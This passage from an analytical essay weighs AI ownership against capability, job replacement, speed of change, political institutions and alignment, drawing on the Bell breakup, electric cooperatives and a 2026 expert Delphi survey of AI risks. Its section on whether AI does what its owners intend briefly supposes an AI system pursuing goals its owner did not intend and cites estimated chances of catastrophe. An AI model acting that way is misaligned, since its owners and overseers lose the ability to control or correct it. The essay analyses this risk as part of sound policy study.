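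In 1984, after another lawsuit, the government separated the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it hadn't. After the break-up, American inventors filed about 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 31%. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but it produced as many top inventions as before. Western Electric's share of the equipment that Bell's companies bought dropped from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The paper also found that oil-related patents rose by about 15% after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

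The contrast between 1956 and 1984 suggests that access to a technology does little to help competitors if the owner still controls how they reach customers. Similarly, an AI company that released a model's weights but also ran the main service through which people used AI agents might face little new competition in that service. But the two remedies were nearly three decades apart, and new technology and regulation in that time may also explain the difference. Patents also measure invention, not whether telephone workers earned more or customers felt less dependent on the company.

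### Who owns the power lines

In the 1930s, the US government began lending money for rural power lines, much of it to cooperatives owned by their customers. According to *Commonalities*, a history of the programme, 350 cooperative projects were supplying 1.5 million farms by the end of 1938, and nearly all American farms had electricity by the mid-1950s. Cheap government-backed loans may have contributed as much to this as customer ownership did.

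Cooperatives and private suppliers are difficult to compare because they serve different places. In 1998, cooperatives earned $7,873 per mile of wire, while investor-owned companies earned $60,921. A raw comparison of their finances would partly measure the difference between farms and suburbs. Jang (2021), in *Firm structure, scale economies, and productivity in the U.S. electric power industry*, used a model of suppliers' costs to study 2001 to 2013. Investor-owned companies were more profitable, but there was no significant difference in physical productivity, meaning how much suppliers produced from given inputs. So ownership may have affected who got the money more than how productive the suppliers were. Low profit isn't necessarily bad for a cooperative's customers, who may prefer lower bills.

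Customer ownership also had disadvantages. In *Ownership Structure and Performances*, Jang found that cooperatives paid more to borrow and had limited access to outside equity, while large investor-owned companies benefited more from their scale. A cooperative that wanted to train a leading AI model would have the same difficulty raising capital and would need far more of it.

Meade and Söderberg (2020), in *Is welfare higher when utilities are owned by customers instead of investors?*, found that customer-owned electricity distributors in New Zealand produced higher welfare than investor-owned ones. They tried to separate ownership from other local differences by using regional air quality rules, which they assumed were related to welfare only through ownership. That assumption could fail if the rules led people to replace wood fires with electric heaters. The electricity evidence gives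 some support to the second premise, but mostly for suppliers that did the same job under similar regulation, and it doesn't show that ownership matters more than the regulation.

### What 272 specialists thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would take further measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective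 measures.

A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The five most severe risks had nearly equal average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no further measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
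| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

In a separate question, all respondents chose the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second, with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks, with 26.8%. One expert called it perhaps the most stubborn risk, because AI's developers are often in the best position to profit from it.

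These numbers show that many specialists take concentrated power seriously, but not that it is the main determinant of AI's effects. A list of deadly diseases wouldn't include smoking, even though smoking contributes to heart disease and lung cancer. Similarly, concentrated ownership could contribute to false information or unemployment, but the experts would have counted the resulting harm under those headings. Wide ownership could contribute to other harms, such as cyberattacks. The definition of power centralisation also combines a cause (the concentration of power and resources) with an effect (greater inequality).

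The experts' two scenarios differed in how much people did to reduce the risks, not in whether there were few owners or many. The experts rated only harms, so the study doesn't show who would receive the benefits of AI, where ownership might matter most. Five years is also too short for the changes in the capital share that would make ownership decisive in the ten-person economy.

The percentages are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a catastrophe from power centralisation runs from 12% to 25% and overlaps with those of the other risks in the table. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so the ranking compares scores from different groups.

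### How capable AI is

AI's abilities determine how much there is to share. They also matter more than ownership in determining whether a skill stays rare enough to take pride in and how much damage one person could do. Marciniak cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which 453 professionals did writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster, and assessors rated their work 18% better. The same company owned the AI throughout, so ownership can't explain the difference.

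Experimental evidence will probably always be stronger for capability than for ownership, because researchers can give an AI tool to half of a group but can't vary who owns the AI industry in the same way. This is a reason for caution about any ranking based on measured effects, since a factor may rank low because it is hard to study.

Ownership better explains how people divide the gain. The experiment shows that the professionals worked faster, but it can't show whether they would go home earlier or earn more, or whether their employer would need fewer of them.

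### How far AI replaces people

Wages depend more directly on whether employers need people than on how many companies supply AI. Employers' need for people also explains more of citizens' power over their governments than the number of suppliers does. In the ten-person economy, a general strike became almost harmless to the government once the machines could run without workers, and this would be true whether one company or a thousand owned the machines.

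Firms don't necessarily replace workers when they adopt AI, and some employ more people as they use more of it. Marciniak cites work by Babina and colleagues, who found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster in both sales and employment, with the gains concentrated among larger firms. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, since growing firms may simply have more money to spend on AI.

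Once AI has replaced most labour, ownership explains people's incomes better than replacement does. Replacement determines what share of total income is wages, and ownership and taxes determine who gets the rest.

### How fast things change

The speed of change matters most during the transition. Suppose the 40 accountants have careers of 40 years and are evenly spread in age, so one retires each year. If AI takes 20 years to halve the number of accountants the practice needs, the practice can shrink to 20 people without dismissing anyone, though it won't hire anyone either. If the same change takes five years, five accountants retire and 15 lose their jobs. The AI has the same owner and ends up equally capable in both cases.

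The speed of change therefore explains more than ownership does about who loses a job in mid-career and whether schools, courts and legislatures have time to respond. Speed matters less to where people end up once the change is over, unless those who gain power early can keep it. Ownership also influences speed, since rivals push one another to move faster, so in a race the number of competitors is hard to separate from the speed of change.

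### Political institutions

The quality of political institutions is probably the strongest alternative to ownership as the main determinant of how advanced AI affects people. Courts decide whether a small shareholder can enforce her claim, and legislatures decide whether someone who owns nothing still gets an income. Institutions also determine whether a powerful supplier has to answer to anyone, so they explain domination better than the number of suppliers does. The coffee countries and the oil states both suggest that the same resource can have very different effects under different governments.

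But owners can also shape institutions. In Brazil, as slavery became harder to sustain, large coffee planters needed another source of labour. An 1850 law allowed newcomers to get public land only by buying it, at prices few could afford, so that they would have to work on the plantations. Historians cited by Nugent and Robinson conclude that the law served the planters' interests. Politics may have come before land ownership in Costa Rica, but in Brazil, people who were already large landowners used politics to keep others from getting land.

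Institutions therefore explain the effects better than ownership does over a few years, when the law is more or less fixed and owners must work within it. Over several decades, it is much harder to tell whether the institutions or the ownership came first.

### Whether AI does what its owners intend

Arguments about who controls AI assume that owners can control their systems. If a system pursues a goal its owner didn't intend, the owner may be legally responsible for damage they had no say in. Experts in the Delphi study estimated about a 17% chance that such misalignment would cause a catastrophe within five years, or 9% with pragmatic measures. Alignment explains disasters of that kind better than ownership does, because distributing an uncontrollable system wouldn't let anyone control it.

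Smaller failures can protect workers' bargaining power. If an AI occasionally makes mistakes in tax returns, the practice has a reason to keep paying accountants to check them. If 100,000 practices use one supplier's model, a fault in it could affect all of them on the same day. They would also share any fault if each owned a copy of the same open-weight model. Using a variety of models would be safer, which a distributed world makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

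Who owns AI matters much more when it reliably does what its owners want. A perfectly obedient AI army would be most dangerous if one person commanded it. Progress on alignment could therefore make ownership more important.

### Which of these can people change?

Ownership might not have the largest effect, but it could still be the best thing to change if it is easier to change than the technology. The history of Bell is discouraging. The government sued in 1949 and didn't get the patents opened until the settlement of 1956. It sued again in 1974, and the break-up took effect ten years later. Open-weight models were about three months behind the leading closed ones in late 2026, so if a court took ten years to break up an AI company, the industry might be unrecognizable by then.

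Other changes in control can happen much faster. A developer can release a model's weights in a day. A legislature can cap fees or give customers a right of appeal within months if enough of its members agree. Slowing AI progress is harder for any one country, because developers elsewhere can continue. Good political institutions usually take much longer to build, and a country can't wait for them if AI is changing quickly.

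How long a change lasts matters as well as how soon it comes. A later government could repeal a fee cap with a single vote, but it would find it harder to take property from millions of owners who could vote against it. Wide ownership could therefore be slow to achieve but hard to reverse. Its protection has limits, and it weakened for Venezuela's coffee farmers when competitive elections gave way to a dictatorship that had a stronger army and needed their support less.
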